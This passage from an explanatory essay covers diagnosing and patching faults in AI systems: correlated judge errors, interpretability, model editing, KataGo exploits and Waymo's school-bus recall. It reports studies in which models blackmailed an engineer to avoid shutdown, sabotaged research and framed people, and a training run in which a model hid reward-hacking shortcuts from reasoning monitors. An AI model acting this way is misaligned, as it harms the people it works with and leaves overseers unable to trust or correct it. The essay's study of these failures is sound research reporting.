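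The industry's usual checks would not have found the error either. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used programs, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. By that measure the program worked properly, and predicting costs was a reasonable choice for a scheme partly meant to save money. The scores looked wrong only to someone who decided that the scheme should go to the sickest patients and then measured sickness separately.

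### Errors without a known right answer

Some errors come to light by themselves, as when a car crashes, a program stops, or a biopsy contradicts a scan. Others may never be noticed. If a model leaves an important exception out of a contract summary, the reader may not open the original. If it wrongly rejects a capable applicant, the employer will not see how well that person would have worked. When nobody recognises such errors, a million copies making them produce no more warnings than one copy.

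Organisations often try to fill this gap by having another AI model check the answers, a method known as "LLM-as-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). It is cheap and fast, and it works best when the judge's errors are independent of those of the model it is checking. Kim and colleagues, whose finding on shared wrong answers was cited earlier, also measured what happens when the two models' errors are correlated.

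They studied more than 350 language models, and the 60% agreement on shared errors came from only one of their datasets. On a larger leaderboard, run by the AI platform Hugging Face, they compared 349 models on 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. Two models choosing their wrong answers at random would have picked the same one 12.7% of the time, but the actual average was 42%, and every pair agreed more often than chance. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and found that the models tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction. Human ratings are a weaker standard than an answer key, since people can reasonably disagree about whether an applicant suits a job.

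When one model judges another's answers, errors that the two share can let wrong answers pass. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong, and the judge also gets 20 of those 30 wrong. If both give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 20, the judge will mark 12 wrong answers as correct. Suppose the judge also gets two questions wrong that the first model got right, and marks those two answers as wrong. The first model will then appear to score 80%, although it answered 70% correctly, and both models would go on making the 12 errors that the judge passed.

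The figures in that example are invented, but Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in real tests. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marks a correct answer wrong when it gets the question wrong itself. A developer that checks its newest model with an older one may therefore underestimate the new model's accuracy.

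Choosing an unrelated model as the judge helps only partly. Models from the same company, with the same underlying design or of similar size agreed more in their errors, but accurate models agreed strongly even without these connections. Customers may also be unable to tell which models are related. One model from Google and one from the software company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. They advise anyone who uses a model as a judge to measure its errors on each model it will assess, using known correct answers. This requires much of the human labour that the judge was supposed to save, at least for a sample of cases.

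Models can still be useful checks on each other. If two of them disagree on a question with a single right answer, at least one is wrong, so a person should look at the case. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, and this check is most likely to miss faults that many models share.

### Tracing a fault inside a trained model

The health algorithm's fault came from a decision that its makers could state in a few words, but many faults in language models have no such obvious source. In ordinary software, an engineer who can reproduce a failure can usually follow the program step by step until it goes wrong. A trained model has no faulty line of code to find, because its behaviour depends on a vast number of weights that training sets automatically. These weights are numbers that determine how strongly one part of the network affects another.

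Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain why researchers cannot read a language model's weights as they would read a program. A single unit contributes to several computations, and what it contributes depends on the context. Researchers can re-describe the network in terms of components with more definite meanings. But those components still share limited space, so the weights can indicate a strong connection between two components that never work together in practice. Someone looking for the cause of an error could waste a lot of time on such a connection. The three researchers studied this problem in a model with only one layer, while commercial language models have many.

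The companies with the most experience of this work have lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards solving particular safety problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact, but a complete account has proved difficult. It now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including investigations into why models misbehaved in specific incidents.

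Lindsey reports more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Engineers can also look for clues to an error in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but this evidence is weakening, which makes the tools more important. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

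Researchers can sometimes trace a particular error without understanding the whole model. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each. It answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers added a certain kind of sentence to each question. They traced much of the effect to one internal feature, a pattern of activity that stands for a particular idea. When they suppressed that feature, accuracy rose to 93%. As with the change of target in the health audit, the researchers altered the suspected cause and checked whether the error went away.

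The team chose this error because it was simple to trigger and easy to measure, and asked readers to treat the result as preliminary. An error that appears only after hours of work on a long task would be much harder to trace. The parts of a network may also be easier to understand than researchers thought. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire found that individual units in the language models they studied are mostly inactive, and that short descriptions can capture what the units do and predict when they will respond. A catalogue of these descriptions could make diagnosis quicker, though an engineer would still have to work out which units combined to produce a given error.

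Developers can look for the source of an error in the training data, the way they graded the model's answers, or the instructions and software around it, and do not always need to trace it to particular weights. They can test a suspected instruction by removing it and running the failed cases again, which may take minutes. Testing suspected training data takes more time and computing, because the developer has to train at least part of the model again without that data. The health researchers trained three complete programs to compare three explanations. The developer of a large language model can seldom do that for every error users report, so it may have to try a patch before it knows the cause.

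## Repairing a trained model

A trained model has no faulty line of code to correct, so its developer has to train it further, alter particular weights, screen its inputs and outputs, rewrite its instructions, or stop using it for some kinds of work.

| Patch | How narrow it is | How soon it can take effect | What it can disturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning | Broad, since the same weights serve many tasks | Days to months | Any other ability of the model |
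| Editing stored associations | One fact, or one batch of facts | Minutes to hours | Facts about similar subjects, and earlier edits |
| A rule or filter outside the model | Whatever matches the rule | Hours to days | Harmless requests that also match |
| A changed instruction | Every conversation that includes it | Minutes | Other tasks under the same instruction |
| A limit on where the system operates | One place, task or group of users | Almost at once | Service to people who relied on it |

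The times are rough and leave out testing, which can take longer than making the change.

### Further training on corrected examples

Developers speak of fine-tuning when they start from the finished model, and of retraining when they repeat a large part of the original training. To fine-tune a model, engineers collect inputs on which it failed and pair each with a good answer. A training program then adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of which makes the good answers slightly more likely. Because the same weights also serve unrelated tasks, engineers often mix in ordinary examples to hold the rest of the behaviour in place. The program in effect minimises

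error on corrected examples + λ · error on ordinary examples,

where λ sets how heavily the old behaviour counts. If λ is too small, the model may lose other skills. If it is too large, the correction may hardly take.

Several different behaviors can fit the same training examples, and the model might learn any of them. Suppose a medical chatbot has told pregnant women that a painkiller is safe, and engineers train it on 200 conversations in which it warns pregnant women about that drug. The model might learn to give that warning, to warn against every painkiller, or to refuse any question that mentions pregnancy.

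The same corrections may repair one model well and another badly, depending on what each model learned beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they should follow, before the usual fine-tuning on good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which principles the documents had described.

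### Editing a stored fact

A developer may not need to retrain a model to fix a single wrong fact. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one fact by altering one matrix of weights.

They first located where a model stored a fact. They gave it a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and recorded its internal activity. Then they ran the prompt again with random noise added to the subject's name, so that the model no longer produced "Paris", and restored the recorded activity one point in the network at a time. Restoring it in certain middle layers, at the end of the subject's name, tended to bring back the right answer.

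ROME treats a weight matrix W in one of these layers as a lookup table. A list of numbers that represents the subject, called the key k, goes in. A list that represents what the model associates with the subject, the value v, comes out, so that Wk ≈ v. To change the fact, an engineer finds the subject's key k* and computes a value v* that would make the model give the new answer. The method then finds a new matrix Ŵ that

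minimises ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*,

where K holds the keys of the model's other associations and V holds their present values. In words, the edited subject must get exactly its new value, and everything else should move as little as possible. The problem has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), where C = KKᵀ.

Nobody can list all of a model's associations, so Meng and his colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

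Under this solution, an edit can also change the output for another key k, which shifts by the correction v* − Wk* multiplied by k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and every key has length 1, this factor is the overlap (dot product) between the two keys. A subject whose key overlaps with the edited one by 0.1 receives a tenth of the change. A shift that small may be harmless, but the shifts from a thousand edits can add up to a large one.

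The same group's later method, MEMIT (2023), can insert thousands of facts together. It spreads the change over several layers and minimises the combined error over old and new associations. Unlike the earlier method, it allows small inaccuracies in the new facts to reduce damage to the old ones.

Both methods require the fault to be a wrong fact about a particular subject. A habit of agreeing with whatever a user proposes has no single subject, so an engineer has no key to look up. Even a successful edit may leave related answers uncorrected. For example, a model that now correctly names the photographer Horacio Coppola as Grete Stern's husband may still be unable to name Coppola's wife.

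### Patches outside the weights

In 2015, Google's photo app labelled two black people as gorillas, and the company responded with a filter that removed the label. When the magazine *Wired* tested the app in 2018, a search for gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys still found nothing, even among photographs of those animals. The filter stopped the app from mislabelling people this way again, but it didn't improve the model's ability to tell people from apes, and users lost a search that had mostly worked.

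Even an accurate filter can block more harmless requests than dangerous ones, because the inputs it should catch are usually rare. Suppose a system receives a million requests a day and 100 of them trigger a fault. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks only 0.1% of the others will stop 95 failures and about 1,000 harmless requests. The developer can make the filter stricter or looser, but as long as some harmless requests resemble the dangerous ones, reducing one kind of error will increase the other.

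Changing an instruction is even quicker. Most products built on language models give the model written instructions before each conversation, and a developer can add or remove a sentence in minutes. But the model may follow that sentence only some of the time. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. When researchers added plausible but wrong advice to the tasks, the model's pass rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. A warning to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss.

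The crudest fix is to limit where or for whom the system is used. A hospital that finds its scan-reading program unreliable on children can stop using it for children the same day, without knowing why it fails. This limit works because staff know each patient's age. A rule against using the program on "unusual" scans would be harder to apply, because staff would first have to recognise which scans are unusual.

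Developers combine these patches. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats training, safeguards that act while the model is in use, monitoring after launch, and trusted access as separate measures. Patches outside the weights don't remove the cause of an error. They can shorten the time people are exposed to it while engineers look for a lasting repair, but they become a problem if the developer stops looking for one.

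### Edited facts in realistic use

A patch can pass every test built from the reported cases and still leave most of the failures in place. Suppose the reported cases are a fifth of the failures a fault causes. A patch that works only on those cases scores 100% on the tests but prevents only 20% of the failures. A patch that also works on half of the remaining cases gets the same score and prevents 60%.

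Model editing was an early example of how far such scores can mislead. Published methods had success rates of about 96% until Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested them in conditions closer to ordinary use. They tried six methods, including MEMIT and a refined version of ROME, on three small open models from 2023 and 2024. From 19,249 questions in three standard question sets, they kept those that each model had answered wrongly. They then applied each correction to a fresh copy of the model and asked the question again.

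On one of these models, Llama-2-7b-chat, only 38.5% of the corrections worked on average. Success rates ranged from 1.2% to 61.1% across methods, with ROME at 58.5%. When the researchers reworded the questions, ROME's rate dropped to 41.1%, so some of its edits worked only for the original wording.

The older tests helped the models in two ways. If a model began its answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" with a wrong word, the test program replaced it with the correct one, "Horacio", before asking for the next word, so one mistake could not lead to another. The program also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. When edited models had to stop by themselves, they often repeated the right name several times or added something false. With ROME on Llama-3-8b, success fell from 78.3% to 55.6% when the researchers let the model finish its answer.

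In practice, faults turn up one after another, so Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 corrections in a row to the same model. The average success rate across the methods and models was 9.3%, and for ROME and MEMIT it was 0.2% or less. A restricted form of fine-tuning did best, at 40.5%, but it severely damaged the models' answers to unrelated questions. GRACE, a method that keeps its edits in a separate memory, left unrelated answers intact, but only about 2% of its corrections worked.

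To see what went wrong as corrections accumulated, the researchers used MEMIT to apply 100 corrections in five batches. Later batches undid earlier corrections, and new corrections became less effective. Akshat Gupta and colleagues had found a similar decline in 2024 when they edited models repeatedly. The forgetting was gradual at first and then abrupt.

Newer methods address part of this criticism. AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues published in 2025, adds a stricter condition to the ROME and MEMIT approach. It allows a change Δ to the weights only if ΔK = 0, where K is a large sample of existing keys, so the values for those keys stay the same. Its developers reported that this improved most such methods by 36.7% on average.

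Later in 2025, several members of Yang's group argued in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that researchers had underrated plain fine-tuning because they had used it badly. In earlier tests, researchers had finished training the model on each correction before starting the next. When the group cycled through all the corrections repeatedly, as in normal training, it could make 100,000 edits without reducing the model's general ability. This method needs all the corrections at once, so it probably suits a developer who saves them for a scheduled update better than one who must fix each fault the day it appears.

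### A Go program and its repaired weakness

Editing tests whether a corrected fact survives rewording. The board game Go has provided a harder test, which is whether repairing one known weakness also repairs similar ones. KataGo, the strongest open Go program, plays far better than any person. Yet researchers trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, even though the opponent was otherwise poor and amateurs can beat it. It steered KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, then captured the whole ring because KataGo failed to detect the threat.

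KataGo's developer began adding such positions to its training in December 2022, and this repair stopped the original opponent from winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained that opponent further against the repaired program, using 8% as much computing as the repair had used. The opponent's win rate rose from 0% to 92% with a slight variation on its old strategy. In February 2024, the developer added positions from newer opponents to the training data. Another variant still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.

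Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough repair, which made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness. In each of nine rounds, they trained an opponent to find a weakness and then trained KataGo to resist it. By the end, KataGo seldom lost to any opponent from the earlier rounds, as long as it searched a little before moving. But the last opponent still won 42% of its games when KataGo searched deeply. A separate opponent, trained with less than 5% as much computation as KataGo, won 81% of its games when KataGo searched to a moderate depth, but only 4% when it searched more deeply.

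The researchers then tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. They built a strong Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that compares distant parts of the board more directly, and it lost 78% of its games to a version of the same attack. They suspect the cause is that these programs learn by playing against copies of themselves, which have the same blind spot and so never exploit it.

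People find the variants about equally easy to handle, so in this case human learning generalised better than the software patch did. A player who understands the trick can counter the whole family of attacks and explain the defence to a beginner, but every other player still has to be told.

The Go experiments were a harsher test than most everyday faults would be, because each new opponent searched for whatever the repair had missed. Protecting KataGo against any fixed strategy was easy. A warehouse robot that stumbles on one kind of reflective floor presents a similarly fixed problem, since the floor doesn't change in response to the repair. But fraudsters and people trying to coax forbidden instructions out of a chatbot do adapt, so a developer who repairs a fault they exploit should expect similar faults to turn up.

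### Teaching a model the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a company looking for the cause of a language model's misbehavior. Anthropic had tested models in fictional dilemmas where they worked as agents with access to email and other tools. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's own Claude 4 models, sometimes behaved very badly. For example, some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

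The team first generated dilemmas similar to those in the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. The average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. The team then trained the model on answers in which the assistant also discussed its values and explained why it was acting as it did, which reduced the rate to about 3%. Nearly tripling the amount of this material reduced it to about 1%.

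A quite different set of examples worked as well with far less text. In these conversations, the assistant gave careful advice to a user who faced an ethical problem, so the assistant itself had no dilemma and no tools to misuse.

| Training material for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, good conduct only | about 30 million | 15% |
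| Dilemmas like the test, good conduct with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical problems | 3 million | about 1% |

The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. The team had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, only slightly lower than with no added training.

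The models in the last two rows of the table scored about the same on the original test, but in a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice did better than the models trained on test-like dilemmas. Anthropic's released models showed a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company had trained on such dilemmas, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have that training. The two models also differ in other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

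Kutasov and colleagues point out another drawback of the obvious patch. If a developer trains a model on cases like those in a test, the model will look repaired on the only measure that had revealed the problem, and the developer can no longer rely much on that test to detect the wider fault.

The team also investigated why the fault existed. The evidence favoured a gap in the training data over two other explanations, that the model's safety training had rewarded bad conduct by mistake or that habits from other training had carried over. Almost all of the safety examples for Claude 4 were plain conversations in which the model had no tools to use. In unfamiliar situations, the model seems to have reverted to patterns learned from general text, including science fiction about rebellious machines.

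Several results fit that explanation. When the team added descriptions of tools to its safety exercises, behaviour on the dilemmas improved faster, even though the exercises never required the tools. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvements from such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores.

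One company got these results on its own small and medium-sized models, and its tests cover a limited number of situations. The team does not fully understand why some of the methods work. Even so, the separate audit makes the results better evidence of a real repair than a high score on the original test.

### When a patch reaches the cause

A patch tends to generalise when the developer can find and change something that all the failures share. The clearest example is the corrected health algorithm, whose makers changed what it predicted. The change applied to every patient it scored, including those no auditor had looked at, so nobody had to collect examples of underrated patients and correct them one by one.

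Filling a gap in the training data can work in the same way, as it seems to have done for Claude. A speech recogniser trained on very few recordings of Scottish speakers will get thousands of their words wrong, and adding more recordings may improve its recognition of many words that nobody reported. The developer still needs to identify the gap correctly. If the new recordings all come from Glasgow newsreaders, a farmer in Aberdeenshire may notice little improvement.

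A repair is less likely to work when the developer knows only which cases failed. The developer can train the model on those cases, but the model may learn their wording, setting or some other accidental feature. More examples may not help if they all resemble the first ones. After training on many ring positions, KataGo was still vulnerable to new variants. Yang and colleagues' edits were even narrower. Each was meant to change one answer and often failed when the question changed.

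To get some idea of which kind of repair they have made, engineers can hold back from training some failures that seem to share the cause but look different on the surface. If the patch fixes those too, it has probably reached something the failures have in common. Engineers also have to check whether the model has become worse at other things, which can happen even after a good repair.

### Repairs that hide a symptom

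Sometimes a patch removes the sign of a fault but leaves the fault itself, or makes it worse. Google found an example in which training acted directly on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The example involved shortcuts, where a model satisfies the program that grades it without properly doing the task, for instance by writing code that recognises the test questions and returns the expected answers.

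Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from the safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. To estimate the effect of such training, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any released model. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

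If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the pressure on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the pressure made the model mention them less often, though one small run cannot show how strong the effect would be in a larger model. Google could detect the problem because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning.

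Training that acts on written reasoning does not always do measurable damage. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that OpenAI discovered it had accidentally graded the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), of several released models during reinforcement learning (RL). Its analyses found no clear loss in how useful that reasoning was for monitoring, but the company could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make the reasoning less informative, and it has kept its policy of not grading models' reasoning.

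## Sending one fix to every copy: the robotaxi recalls

A developer with a working patch still has to get it onto every copy. If it runs all the copies itself, it can replace them within days without asking anyone, but if other people hold the copies, it can only offer the patch.

### Copies the developer cannot update

Most people use large language models through servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. When the developer changes the model on those servers, users get the new version with their next request. Some developers, however, publish a model's weights so that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. If a developer then finds a fault, it can publish corrected weights, but it can't delete the old ones from other people's computers, and it may not know who has them.

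Many organisations customise a downloaded model by training it further on their own data. This changes the weights, so replacing them with the corrected ones would erase the customisation. The organisation would have to repeat its training on the corrected model and test the result. An organisation that got the model from someone who had already customised it may never hear about the fault.

Customers of a hosted model can also fall behind, sometimes deliberately. Developers often let business customers pin a version, which means they keep using one release after newer ones appear. A bank that has spent months testing a model has good reason to do this, because an update might break something that works. But the bank also keeps that version's faults until it moves to a newer one or the developer retires the old one.

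Suppose that 1,000 organisations use a model with a fault that causes one failure a week in each organisation. When the developer releases a patch, 700 organisations receive it immediately, 200 have pinned the old version and upgrade after six months, and 100 run downloaded copies that they never update. In the following year, the pinned copies fail 5,200 times and the downloaded copies another 5,200 times. Without the patch, the model would have failed 52,000 times, so the patch prevents 80% of the failures that year, but the downloaded copies continue to fail for as long as they are used.

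### A fault in 3,067 cars

Robotaxis are among the easiest AI systems to send a fix to. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, owns all its cars and updates their software itself. Its recalls therefore test, under favourable conditions, Templeton's 2018 prediction that a self-driving car's mistake will generally not happen again once a team has fixed it.

One of these recalls concerned Waymo cars that stopped for school buses but drove on too soon. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm, a folding sign on the side of the bus, extended. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that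 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car that had properly stopped for a school bus as an obstruction, and moved it on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The fault came from the combination of the old feature and the new prediction method. The old feature had not caused this behaviour before, and the new method might have seemed sound in a test without a stopped school bus. The fault was also a regression, meaning that an update broke something the system used to do correctly. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 vehicles in the recall had the defect.

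Most cars received the release in mid-September. The first event that Waymo later attributed to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm folded back. Waymo's monitoring detected the event, and the police did not issue a ticket. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such incidents found the cause. On 30 October, Waymo decided to send a correction without waiting for its next regular release.

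| Stage | Dates in 2025 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First known event to the decision to send out a patch | 22 September to 30 October | 38 days |
| Decision to the start of the rollout | 30 October to 5 November | 6 days |
| Rollout to every car | 5 to 17 November | 12 days |

Distribution took about a fifth of these eight weeks. Waymo could have made it faster, but it chose a staged rollout, which means updating a small share of copies first and widening the release if nothing goes wrong. If the cars received the patch at an even pace, the average car waited six days after the rollout began. In exchange for the delay, Waymo got some protection against sending a bad patch to the whole fleet at once.

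NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened a federal investigation on 17 October, gives Waymo's driving as about two million miles a week. At that pace, the fleet covered some 18 million miles between mid-September and the end of the rollout. NHTSA had acted on a media report from Atlanta, where a car stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front and along its side near children who were getting off. The agency had only this one incident on file but thought earlier ones were likely because the cars drove so far.

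Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, 23 days after it had updated the last car. Despite the word "recall", no car had to visit a workshop and no owner had to respond to a letter. Manufacturers of privately owned cars have to persuade each owner to accept a repair, and some owners never do. Waymo's patch had reached every copy, as a full fix requires, and the company could give the date when this happened.

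### Violations after the update

Austin's school district soon reported that the cars were still passing its buses. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter the district's lawyers sent Waymo on 20 November, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. In one case, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

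Those five are weak evidence against the patch because Waymo did not finish the rollout until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may still have had the old software. Later violations are harder to explain this way. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, all after Waymo had updated every car.

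In early December, the district had also offered its buses and a parking lot for tests. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that for a four-hour session, Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, said two or three more violations followed.

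A patch for the fault behind the recall might not have stopped all of these. In that fault, a car moved on because the software misjudged who had priority. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that its cars also had trouble recognising a bus's signals. That would be a separate fault with the same result.

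The earlier counts also suggest more than one cause. Waymo's engineers found the fault while investigating "increased rates" of passing school buses, so its cars presumably passed some buses before the increase. Waymo linked only 12 tickets to the fault, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November. At least seven of Austin's 19 violations therefore either had another cause or had not yet led to a ticket Waymo could count.

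#### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The incident on 12 January is the best documented. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop when a school bus picked up students on East Oltorf Street at about 7:55 a.m. Three other vehicles passed the bus. The Waymo's software then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

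The car had stopped properly, but a worker gave it the wrong answer. Updating the software on 3,067 cars did not prevent that mistake. Retraining that worker would not correct the other workers, so Waymo might do better to change the procedure, for instance by requiring a second worker to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. The safety board had not determined the probable cause when it published the report, so the software may have contributed in ways that are not yet public.

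#### How much the violations fell

Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations by 20 November, and The Texas Tribune put its total at 25 tickets in early March. The six added in those 15 or so weeks average 0.4 a week, or 0.5 excluding about three weeks of school holidays. The earlier rate was 1.5 a week, so it fell by roughly two-thirds to three-quarters. The numbers are small, and the size of Waymo's Austin fleet may have changed, but the drop is consistent with a patch that removed one important cause and left others.

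National figures are harder to interpret. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says the query will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said every car had the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential and has not found that the fix failed.

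The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose there were 30 incidents in the nine weeks before the rollout ended and 40 in the next 30 school weeks. Then 57% would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by 60%. Waymo also had more cars on the road by 2026, and people may have watched them more closely once the problem was public. But the fix did not remove every cause, since NHTSA counted enough later incidents to open a new inquiry.

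#### Waymo's defence

Waymo reported no collisions from the fault and said its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians as they passed the buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that, when Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed the software fixes were sufficient and declined to suspend service in school districts. In November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, Waymo said it had improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

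That would be a marked improvement if it reflects how the cars drive. But schools close for the summer, and a car can pass a bus illegally without anyone issuing a ticket, as happened in the first known event. NHTSA's confidential total could show whether the incidents stopped when the tickets did.

Waymo also defends its overall record, telling FOX 7 Austin that its cars have one-twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians as human benchmarks would predict. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites the company's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Both figures come from Waymo and cover crashes, not traffic violations. A fleet can crash less often than people do and still have a shared fault around school buses. In that case, the low average crash rate is good evidence for keeping the cars in service, but poor evidence for letting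 them drive past schools when school buses are running.

The lack of collisions is reassuring, but it doesn't mean the fault is harmless. Other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses in the United States from 2014 to 2023, according to NHTSA figures quoted by FOX 7 Austin. Deaths are rare compared with violations, so a dangerous fault could easily cause a few dozen violations without injuring anyone.

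### What the Austin driver comparison can show

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of people ticketed for passing a school bus in the first semester did not receive a second ticket. He later told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". An opinion article in School Transportation News gives the reoffending rate as 1%, rather than the 2% that Pickford's figure implies.

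The 98% figure is weak evidence that a first ticket changed how anyone drove, because most ticketed drivers probably wouldn't have committed another violation within months anyway. Suppose 500,000 people drive near Austin's school buses and 7,000 violations are spread randomly among them over a semester. Each driver then has about a 1.4% chance of a ticket. Someone ticketed halfway through the semester has about a 0.7% chance of another before it ends, even if the fine doesn't change how they drive, so more than 99% of ticketed drivers would not receive a second ticket. In reality, repeats should be more common than that, because some people meet buses every day and some are more careless than others.

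The robotaxis would look almost as good if the district counted them individually, as it counts people. Suppose Waymo had 200 cars in Austin and the 25 tickets were distributed among them at random. About 23 or 24 cars would have at least one ticket, and only one or two would have more than one. About 94% of the ticketed cars would therefore have no repeat violation, even if nobody had repaired anything.

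Pickford had good reason not to count them that way. The cars run the same software, so a ticket to one is a warning about all of them, which is much less true of tickets to human commuters. It is reasonable to treat the fleet as a single driver who kept offending after repeated tickets, but that driver covers as much ground as hundreds of people and so meets far more school buses than any one of them.

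Neither Waymo nor the district has published the rate of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, which would be the most useful comparison. Austin recorded about 7,000 violations a year by all drivers and 25 by Waymo, or about 0.36% of the total. Robotaxis broke the law less often per encounter than other drivers only if they made up more than 0.36% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. This threshold is approximate because the two counts may not cover the same period. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report gives no figures.

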